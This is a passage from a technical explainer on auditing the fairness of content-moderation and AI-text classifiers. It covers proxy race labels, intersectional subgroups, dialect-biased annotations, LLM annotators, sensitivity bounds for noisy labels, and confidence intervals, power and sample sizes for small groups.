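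These calculations assume that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. If they are related, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from one race and 30 from another, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who guesses race from the neighbourhood assigns everyone in the rich one to the first race and everyone in the poor one to the second. The measured approval rates are then 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

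The same thing could happen in moderation if a dialect classifier and a filter react to the same words. A Black author's post without those words would pass the filter and be counted as white-aligned English. A white author's post with them would be flagged and counted as African American English. Both mistakes would widen the apparent gap between Black and white authors. They aren't mistakes if the auditor only wants to compare dialects, which is a good reason to report the result as a dialect gap. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard English. In most cases the gap was smaller among tweets with the same keyword, but it did not disappear. Keywords therefore explain part of the dialect gap, but this comparison doesn't measure the gap between Black and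 white authors.

A proxy can exaggerate or understate a disparity, and it is hard to predict which. In a dataset of 17 million mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that assigning each applicant to one race by neighbourhood exaggerated the gap in approvals, while weighting each applicant by the probability of each race understated it. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) reports that errors in the surname-and-address method generally make disparities look smaller. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows that proxies and census data generally cannot determine the size of a disparity on their own. An auditor who uses a proxy should therefore check it on at least a sample of authors whose groups are known.

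### Two attributes at once

Even perfect labels can hide a disparity if the auditor looks at one attribute at a time. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that flags all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. If the four groups have equal numbers of harmless posts, the false positive rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
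|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race finds no gap, and neither does an audit by gender.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found a less extreme real case in commercial gender classifiers, with error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), found that Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. On age classification, their error rates still differed by about 29 percentage points between darker-skinned women and the group with the fewest errors. Combinations also matter when the groups are the targets of hate speech. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy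 on one dataset was 37% lower for posts targeting Black women.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and many will contain too few posts to measure. The auditor also cannot demand equal rates for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. They prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup can take an impractical amount of computation, although standard learning methods worked well on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

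*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, December 2025) reports an audit of 16 programs that try to detect AI-written text. The audit used 41,743 essays by American school students, with recorded data on each student's gender, race, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. Students wrote all of the essays, so every essay that a detector attributed to a machine was a false positive.

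The researchers first examined each attribute separately, allowing for the length and predictability of the essay. They counted an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for more than 5% of the model's explanatory power. Race met this standard for only two detectors, and in opposite directions, but several detectors were more likely to flag essays by English learners.

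The results changed when they divided the students into 16 subgroups by all four attributes. They report that seven detectors misclassified essays by non-White English learners more often, but only one did so for White English learners. Their detailed results support only six, because Binoculars, one of the seven, flagged some of the non-White learners slightly less often than other students. Three of the six misclassified non-White learners' essays 10 to 16 percentage points more often.

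The evidence that these detectors wrongly flag non-White English learners is strong, but the contrast with White learners is less certain. There were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a gap of the same size was much less likely to reach significance for White learners. Stowe and colleagues similarly note that the lack of significant results for the 208 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students does not show that the detectors are unbiased.

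The category "non-White" also combined groups that the detectors treated differently. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students, but less likely to flag essays by Black students. These differences partly cancel when the groups are merged, which may be one reason race seemed to matter so little at first.

### Texts of unknown group

Some texts will have no group label, and these can be kept as a separate group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* does this with the 74 of its 790 test videos that had no confident language label. Discarding them could have hidden a disparity if the classifier treated them differently.

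Unlabelled texts are rarely a random sample. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) cites research showing that language-identification systems work less well on African American English, so an audit that drops texts labelled "unknown language" may lose many of the posts most likely to be wrongly flagged. The number of unlabelled cases can also depend on the auditor's settings. When Chen and colleagues raised the probability required to assign a race from 50% to 90%, the share of mortgage applicants with no assigned race rose from 6.5% to 63%.

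Suppose a language detector can't assign 200 of B's 800 harmless posts to a group, and 50 of B's 80 wrongful flags fall on those posts. If the auditor drops the unassigned posts, B has 30 wrongful flags among 600 harmless posts, and its measured FPR falls from 10% to 5%. If the auditor keeps them as an unknown group, that group has an FPR of 25%, which is a clear reason to investigate.

Filling in the missing labels is also risky. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021), almost 19% of the scientific articles had a first author whose surname could not be matched to a racial distribution. Assigning those authors the racial mix of the US population would have overcounted Black and Hispanic authors and undercounted Asian authors. Gosciak and colleagues found that standard methods for filling in race did not reliably correct errors from reporting delays.

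By keeping unplaced posts in a separate "unknown" group, the auditor can see how much the conclusion depends on the missing labels. If all 200 unplaced posts belong to B, the false positive rates are 2.5% for A and 10% for B. If they all belong to A, the rates are 7% (70 of 1,000) for A and 5% for B. Without better labels for those posts, the auditor can't tell which group the filter wrongly flags more often.

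## When the labels themselves are biased

Even if an auditor knows which group every post belongs to, the labels that mark posts as harmful or harmless may be wrong. A mislabeled post is counted in the wrong row of the matrix. If annotators mislabel one group's posts more often than another's, a fair classifier can look biased, or real bias can go unnoticed.

### How a perfect classifier fails an audit

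Suppose group L has 200 harmful and 800 harmless posts. Annotators label all the harmful posts correctly, but they also mark 80 of the harmless ones as harmful, perhaps because they misread a dialect. The test set then has 280 posts labelled harmful and 720 labelled harmless.

A perfect classifier flags the 200 harmful posts and passes the rest. The audit counts the 80 mislabelled posts as misses, which gives an FNR of 80 / 280, or 28.6%. A second classifier has learned to copy the annotators, so it flags all 280 posts labelled harmful. The audit finds no errors, although this classifier wrongly flags 80 of the 800 harmless posts.

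| | Measured FPR | Measured FNR | True FPR | True FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier that copies the annotators | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

If a second group has the same true counts but its labels are correct, the perfect classifier fails equalized odds by 28.6 percentage points and the copying classifier passes. A developer who tried to close the perfect classifier's gap would lower the threshold for L, and the filter would start removing harmless posts.

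Demographic parity reverses the result because it ignores the labels. The perfect classifier flags 20% of both groups, while the copying one flags 28% of L and 20% of the other group. But this helps only if the auditor has an independent reason to think the base rates are equal, since the labels suggest they aren't.

Annotators can also miss harmful posts. If they miss 80 of L's 200, a perfect classifier has a measured FPR of 9.1% (80 / 880), and a classifier that copies the annotators' labels has no measured errors even though it misses 40% of the harmful posts.

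A classifier can learn to repeat labelling mistakes only if they follow a pattern. If the 80 mislabelled posts share features of a dialect, it can learn to flag those features. If the annotators made mistakes at random, it can't predict those mistakes on new posts, and even a perfect classifier will appear to make errors. The training and test sets often come from the same labelled dataset, so a patterned mistake appears in both. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same problem with image models, where comparing predictions with annotations understates severe label bias once a model has learned the corrupted annotations.

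Systematic errors in training labels can harm fairness more than a shortage of data can. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's positive training examples as negative. This affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

### Labels for tweets in African American English

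*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence of such a pattern. The study used two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. A dialect classifier estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

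They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors by dialect. The false positive rates below are for the label "offensive" in the first collection and "abusive" in the second.

| Collection | Dialect | Accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, "offensive" | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First, "offensive" | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Second, "abusive" | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
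| Second, "abusive" | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it classified nearly half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect as offensive. Both can be true only if the test set contained few non-offensive tweets in the dialect. Since the classifier's error rate on African American English was 5.7%, at most about 12% of the test tweets in that dialect can have had a label other than "offensive".

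These rates are based on the assumption that the crowd workers' labels are correct, so they may understate the gap. If some tweets labelled offensive were harmless and the classifier flagged most of them, those flagged tweets should count as false positives too.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. Among users who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. This comparison avoids the biased labels, but it assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, as the researchers acknowledge. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* also reports a dialect gap in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

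A correlation between dialect and labels doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong, since the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content. To test the annotators, Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three sets of workers. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged tweets in African American English offensive to anyone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they received the race instructions.

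Because the tweets were the same, the extra information must have changed the ratings. The experiment doesn't establish which ratings were correct, though. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. About 75% of the workers were white.

### Whose judgement the labels record

Annotators' beliefs can matter more than their race. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (a correlation of 0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

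The same annotators could therefore under-label attacks on Black people, which would hide misses in an audit by target, and over-label posts in African American English, which would hide wrongful flags in an audit by dialect. The evidence for the under-labelling is far stronger. Sap and colleagues also compared ratings of 571 posts with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from other people. The researchers describe this as a pilot study, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

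Whether annotators speak a dialect may matter in a way that their race alone does not. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only the labels of Black annotators fluent in the dialect. Against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate of 60% for anger, compared with 25% for other tweets. On joy, anger and disgust, the better-performing models agreed more with annotators who didn't speak the dialect than with those who did.

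The fluent annotators generally reported more anger than the others, so the higher FPR is unlikely to come from a reluctance to label tweets as angry. But there were only three fluent annotators, and one person labelled about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets.

People also disagree about what counts as fair moderation. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar comments about different groups and asked whether deleting only one would be unfair. Answers differed by age, politics and education. The researchers then trained a separate model on each demographic group's answers and weighted the models equally, so the groups with the most answers didn't dominate. For people who belonged to particular combinations of groups, this predicted answers better than a single model that gave every answer equal weight.

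### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use large language models to label text, which can replace one source of bias with another. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Eighteen models labelled the African American English version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was about 9 percentage points. The pairs were few and written for the study, but the bias appeared in models from companies in several countries.

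Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human ones, is unlikely to reveal that the model misreads a dialect. A small set may contain few texts in the dialect. If the human annotators misread the dialect too, agreement with them will make the model look reliable.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater calls comments hateful. All nine language models tested called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. Their thresholds also varied by target group. Relative to the human scale, all nine more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful, and most less readily rated comments about gay people as hateful. An audit by target group that uses labels from such a language model could therefore show a false gap between these two groups or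 hide a real one. However, the study compares the models with human raters, who may also apply different thresholds to different groups.

### Ways to check the labels

Taking the majority label from several annotators per post removes some errors if the annotators make their mistakes independently. If each of three annotators independently mislabels 20% of posts, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If all three mislabel the same 20% because they misread a dialect in the same way, the majority is still wrong on 20%. Annotators can therefore agree closely and still produce biased labels. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove bias either, since *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found groups whose disagreements roughly cancelled out.

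The auditor can build a separate matrix from each set of labels instead of merging them. If dialect speakers mark 200 of L's posts as harmful and other annotators mark 280, the copying classifier's FPR is 10% on the first set and 0% on the second. Publishing both figures shows readers that the result depends on whose labels the auditor uses. This requires enough labels from each group of annotators, and it assumes that the auditor has grouped them by a characteristic that accounts for their disagreement. A split by race would have missed much of the disagreement that Sap and colleagues found between people with different attitudes.

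Experts can also relabel a sample of posts. The sample must include posts on which the classifier and the original label agree, because all 80 of the copying classifier's wrongful flags are among them. Experts should find about 14 harmless posts in a random sample of 50 from the 280 it flagged.

Relying on experts' labels assumes that the experts have the necessary context and don't share the annotators' bias. Context can change many labels. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports an error rate of 48.7% in a hate-speech dataset after reviewers considered who was speaking and in what setting. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research finding that experts and crowd workers are prone to similar biases.

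Templates that vary only the group's name, as in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), avoid the problem by fixing the correct label in advance.

### How wrong the labels would have to be

If relabelling is too expensive, the auditor can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal risk scores. Their data record arrests, so people who reoffend without being caught have the wrong label. The equivalent in moderation is a harmful post that annotators marked as harmless. If a group has *k* such posts, its true FPR lies between

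(FP − *k*) / (FP + TN − *k*) and FP / (FP + TN − *k*).

The lower limit applies if the filter flagged all *k* posts, because those flags would be correct, and the upper limit applies if it flagged none.

In the opening example, B has 80 apparent false positives and 720 true negatives, and A's FPR is 2.5%. If A's labels are correct, B's true FPR can be as low as A's only if at least 62 of those 80 flags were correct (*k* ≥ 62), because (80 − 62) / (800 − 62) is 2.4%. That seems unlikely, and reviewers could check by relabelling just those 80 posts.

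In group L, the labeling errors go in the opposite direction, with harmless posts labeled harmful. If 80 of the 280 harmful labels are wrong, the copying classifier's true FPR must be 10%, because it flagged all 280 posts. Under the same assumption, the perfect classifier's FPR could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, because the auditor doesn't know which labels are wrong.

Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, assuming that the arrest data were accurate for Black defendants but missed some reoffending by white ones. If the data missed reoffending by 12% of white defendants, the two groups would have the same base rate, but the disparities would grow under most assumptions about who those defendants were. COMPAS passed a test of calibration across races on the recorded arrests, but it could fail if the data missed reoffending by 4% of white defendants, and at 7% it might fail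 no matter which defendants were involved.

The basic version of the method assumes labels are wrong in only one direction and that one group's labels are correct, although Fogliato and colleagues show how to drop the second assumption. The auditor also needs outside evidence about how many errors are plausible. Without assumptions about which labels are wrong, the limits can be too wide to be useful. For example, with 12% hidden reoffending, the probability that COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender could be from 51% to 84%. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends sensitivity analysis to other problems, including biased selection of the data.

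### Whether a correct label exists

The example of group L assumes that 80 labels are wrong, which some researchers would question for a concept such as toxicity. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that people hold different valid beliefs about what is hateful and that "there is no single objective truth". If so, L has no "true" FPR, and having dialect speakers relabel the data replaces one opinion with another.

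Some annotators seem to disagree because they notice the same things in a text but apply different standards when labeling it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. Pairs who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who agreed, and carelessness would be a poor explanation for that. Annotators also disagreed over calls to action in the COUNTER dataset of extremist posts.

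However, an auditor doesn't need a neutral definition of toxicity to test whether a platform follows its own rules. If the policy permits reclaimed slurs and annotators marked 80 such posts as violations, those labels are wrong under the policy. According to *CoPE* (2025), policies for frontline reviewers generally aim to leave as little as possible to personal judgement.

Detailed guidelines can make labels much more consistent. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.20 among people who gave their personal view and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. A short definition of hate speech did not help (0.15). But consistent labels can still be biased, because guidelines have gaps and may encode one group's view.

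O'Herlihy and Català (2026), two Reddit employees, tested a similar approach in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*. They used a language model to check whether the platform's written rules could support each of more than 193,000 moderation decisions made by another model. About 80% of the decisions that looked like false negatives when compared with human moderators' decisions were defensible under the rules. In roughly 6% of cases, the moderation model and the human agreed on a decision that the rules didn't support, which an ordinary confusion matrix would count as correct.

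These figures depend on the judgement of the auditing model, which may itself be biased. The standard is also too lenient for a fairness audit. O'Herlihy and Català count a decision as defensible if the rules could reasonably support it, and they found that the rules were ambiguous in 18% to 25% of cases. If a filter removed every ambiguous post from one group and passed every ambiguous post from another, all of those decisions would be defensible. The auditor therefore has to compare how the filter treats ambiguous posts from each group.

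People may also disagree about what a policy requires. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged which of two models had made the better decision under the rules of the social network Bluesky, and their kappa was only 0.27. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that even in criminal law, where the definitions are strictest, experts may reach different judgements.

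Applying a policy accurately does not make the policy fair. If a platform bans every use of a slur, a filter that applies the ban perfectly has no errors in any group's matrix, but it removes many more posts by people who have reclaimed the word. Comparing flag rates across groups would reveal the difference, and those people would have a complaint against the rule itself.

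## Small groups and sampling error

Even when every label is correct, a matrix describes only the posts in the test set. Another sample from the same platform would give slightly different rates, and could give very different ones for a small group. The auditor therefore needs to know how large a gap between groups could arise by chance.

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak audited MTikGuard, a published classifier that uses the images, speech and on-screen text of TikTok clips to find content unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the system from its description, ran it on 790 test clips and compared its errors by language. Their language-detection software gave no confident answer for 74 clips, which form a third group. The published rates and group sizes imply these matrices:

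| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, harmful | 324 (TP) | 16 (FN) |
| Vietnamese, harmless | 14 (FP) | 128 (TN) |
| English, harmful | 184 (TP) | 4 (FN) |
| English, harmless | 4 (FP) | 42 (TN) |
| Unknown language, harmful | 62 (TP) | 0 (FN) |
| Unknown language, harmless | 2 (FP) | 10 (TN) |

The rates are:

| | Vietnamese | English | Unknown language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 482 | 234 | 74 |
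| Accuracy | 93.8% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| FNR | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| FPR | 9.9% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Harmless clips | 142 | 46 | 12 |
| 95% interval for the FPR | 6.0–15.9% | 3.4–20.3% | 4.7–44.8% |

### Twelve harmless clips

The unknown-language group has the highest accuracy and also the highest FPR. The classifier caught all 62 of the group's harmful clips and made only two mistakes in 74 decisions. But both mistakes were wrongful flags, and the group has only 12 harmless clips, so its FPR is 2/12, or about 17%.

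The group's FPR is therefore based on those 12 clips, not all 74. With one fewer wrongful flag, it would be 8.3%, the lowest of the three.

Harmless clips are scarce in this test set because each of three harmful categories has about as many clips as the safe one. On most platforms, the FNR is instead calculated from the smaller sample. At the average rate in *HateDay*, 10,000 random tweets would include only about 70 hateful ones to divide among the groups. Some categories in the COUNTER dataset are also small.

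### An interval for each rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for an observed rate *r* in a sample of *n* posts is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*).

For a group with 2 wrongful flags among 12 harmless clips, the 95% Wald interval for the false positive rate (FPR) runs from −4% to 38%, although a rate can't be negative. The classifier missed none of the group's 62 harmful clips, so the interval for the false negative rate (FNR) runs from 0% to 0%, as if the classifier could never miss one.

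The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models and found that intervals based on it are usually too narrow. Even with 100 test items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement, were also unreliable.

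They recommend the Wilson interval, which Subasi and Chudziak used. It contains every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising:

[*r* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*² / *n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The Wilson interval for 2 out of 12 runs from 4.7% to 44.8%. An auditor who mistakenly used the group's full size of 74 for *n* would get an interval of 10% to 27%, which is less than half as wide. For 0 out of 62, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 5.8%.

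All these intervals assume the posts are independent. If several posts come from one creator, the classifier may get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the sample contains less information than the same number of independent posts would. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails in small samples. The intervals also describe only one trained model, and retraining it with another random seed would add variation.

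### Testing the gap

The largest FPR gap is 8.0 percentage points, between the unknown-language and English groups. Subasi and Chudziak tested this gap with Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts. The classifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 58 harmless clips in these two groups. If the classifier treats the groups alike, any six of the 58 clips are equally likely to be the wrongly flagged ones. The unknown-language group would then have two or more of the six 36% of the time, and none 23% of the time.

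The two-sided test adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one. That includes both of these cases, so the *p*-value is 0.59. A gap usually counts as significant if *p* is below 0.05.

Three groups form three pairs, and each pair has an FPR gap and an FNR gap, so there are six tests. The more tests an auditor runs, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction compensates by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match. The largest FNR gap had a *p*-value of 0.15 before correction. After correction, no *p*-value was below 0.44.

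### Why this is no proof of fairness

A test can fail to find a gap because the gap is absent or because the sample is too small. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gap of a given size. Subasi and Chudziak estimated by simulation that the comparison between the unknown-language and English groups had a power of about 11%, so if the true gap were as large as the observed one, about nine in ten such audits would miss it.

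With these sample sizes, the audit would have the usual 80% power to detect a higher FPR in the unknown-language group than in English clips only if the group's true FPR were 45% to 50%, around five times the English rate. For Vietnamese clips, the true FPR would have to be about 27% to 30%. A platform could wrongly flag Vietnamese clips at twice the English rate and probably pass this audit.

An interval for the gap shows the uncertainty more clearly than a *p*-value. Combining the two Wilson intervals by a standard method gives a range from about −9 to +37 percentage points, so the filter could be more lenient towards the unknown-language clips or far harsher on them. The data would support a claim of fairness only if the whole interval lay within the range of gaps that the auditor considers acceptable.

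Even a significant gap for the "unknown" group would be hard to interpret, because the language detector assigns that label. The group may combine clips in several languages with clips with almost no speech.

### What the audit found earlier in the pipeline

Subasi and Chudziak also tested earlier stages, where they could use all 790 clips. The system cuts each clip's text to 64 word pieces, the fragments into which the model splits words, before the classifier reads it. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for English. The difference was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.042 after correction).

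They attribute the result to the way the model splits Vietnamese, which takes 6.9% more word pieces per character, but that increase seems too small to explain it. Keeping 57.4% of the text under a limit of 64 pieces implies a median length of about 111 pieces, and keeping 76.2% implies about 84, a difference of roughly a third. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text. They treat the amount of text as equal because a test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.18), but a null result doesn't establish equality, either here or for the FPR.

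They also trained a simple model to predict a clip's language group from the output of the classifier's text component. Its macro-F1 was 0.71, against 0.30 when they shuffled the group labels. A model trained on the video component's output scored 0.34, against 0.33 with shuffled labels. I would give the text result little weight as evidence of unfairness, because a component that processes text in several languages will almost inevitably represent which language it is processing.

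The audit therefore found unequal input but did not find unequal decisions. The classifier may work well on shortened text, or the shortening may cause errors that 58 harmless clips are too few to reveal. Retraining the system with a higher limit could help show which is true, but Subasi and Chudziak did not do this.

### The largest gap is biased upward

The largest observed gap among several groups also tends to overstate the true gap, because the highest and lowest observed rates are often extreme partly by luck. Suppose ten groups have 50 harmless posts each, and the filter's true FPR is 10% for all of them. The true gap is zero, but the highest observed rate will exceed the lowest by about 13 percentage points on average. The average gap falls to about 5 points with only two such groups, and to about 4 with ten groups of 500 harmless posts each.

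The bias also exists when the true rates differ. On average, the difference between the observed rates of the two groups with the highest and lowest true rates equals the true gap. But the auditor reports the difference between the highest and lowest observed rates, which may come from other groups and is never smaller than the observed difference between those two.

If all three TikTok language groups had a true FPR of 10%, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9 to 10 points with groups of 142, 46 and 12 harmless clips. The observed gap of 8 points is slightly smaller than that.

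Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this effect by dividing about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups of equal size. They summarised the differences between groups in six ways, including the highest rate minus the lowest and the ratio of the two. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. An audit could therefore report a larger disparity across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true disparities are the same.

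They recommend measuring the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias has a simple form. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

The sampling variance of a group's rate is approximately *r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*, so the auditor can estimate it and subtract it from the observed variance between groups. In the example with ten groups, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018. If the observed variance is also about 0.0018, the corrected estimate is about zero.

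An ordinary bootstrap interval for this corrected variance is still wrong, because the observed rates already contain sampling noise and redrawing the posts adds a second round of it. In a simulation with 100 groups and no true differences, none of the 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero. Lum and colleagues therefore use a "double-corrected" estimator, which subtracts the noise from both rounds. Its intervals contained the true variance 93% to 99.7% of the time.

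Without the correction, a model that predicts income from US census data seemed to have different true positive rates by race and by age. With the correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. Very small groups in the data explain much of the change. For example, the oldest age band made up 0.1% of the test set.

The corrected variance is harder to explain to a non-specialist than a gap, and it doesn't show which group has the worst rate. An auditor could report it with every group's rate and interval, and the gap that chance alone would produce.

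### Planning the sample

An auditor who can collect data should calculate the necessary sample size first. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for two groups. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂) / (expected gap − tolerated gap)]².

Here *n* is the total number of posts in both groups, and *σ* measures how noisy the rate is in each group. For the FPR,

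*σ*² = FPR × (1 − FPR) / share of the group's posts that are harmless.

Dividing by the harmless share accounts for the problem with the 12 clips. The smaller a group's share of harmless posts, the more posts the auditor must collect to measure its FPR.

At the observed rates, *σ* is 0.93 for the unknown-language group and 0.64 for the English group. Confirming a gap of 8.0 points, with no tolerated gap, would take about 3,000 clips, about 530 of them harmless. The test set has 308 clips from these groups, 58 of them harmless. Showing that the true gap exceeds a tolerated gap of 3 points would take about 7,700 clips.

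The formula assumes that the auditor divides the sample between the groups in proportion to *σ*. Equal numbers are best only when *σ* is the same for both groups. Here, about 59% of the clips should come from the unknown-language group, even though that group is much smaller in the test set.

The required sample size also depends on the fairness criterion. Singh and colleagues compared a model's income predictions for white and Black people. Detecting a 9-point gap in the share predicted to have a high income required 855 people, while detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates required 1,379.

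The expected gap is the least reliable part of any such plan. The 8-point gap comes from two wrongful flags in one group and four in the other, and it is the largest of three gaps, so it could easily be an overestimate. If the true gap were half as large, the auditor would need roughly four times as many clips. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter to the people affected.

### Tests that adapt to group size

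Auditors often can't collect more data and have to judge groups of very different sizes. Many call a gap unfair if it exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They audited models on two standard datasets, splitting each at random into training and test data 20 times. The gap for one small group exceeded a 10-point limit in about half of the splits. One large group had a statistically significant gap that fell below the limit.

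Their method compares a group's flag rate with the rate for everyone else. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 flagged posts and 30 passed posts, it uses a conventional test based on the bell curve. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, and draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution. The middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates form an interval, and the method reports a disparity if that interval excludes zero.

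The Bayesian approach gives almost the same interval for a single rate as Wilson's formula. For the unknown-language group's FPR, the interval is about 5% to 45%.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated a "resolution limit", the group size below which no result could be significant. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of 10 shows a significant disparity only if at least six of its decisions are unfavourable. If 90% are unfavourable, a group whose decisions are all unfavourable needs at least 35 members to show one. By symmetry, if a filter flags 10% of all posts, a group with no flagged posts needs at least 35 posts before the auditor can conclude that the filter is more lenient towards it.

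*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns these intervals into a score that counts only the part of a gap that noise can't explain. A gap with an interval from 4 to 12 points scores 4, and one whose interval includes zero, such as the TikTok gap, scores 0. This avoids treating noise as unfairness, but a score of 0 can mean either that a group is treated fairly or that it is too small to judge. An auditor who publishes such a score should also give the group sizes and mark the smallest groups as unresolved.

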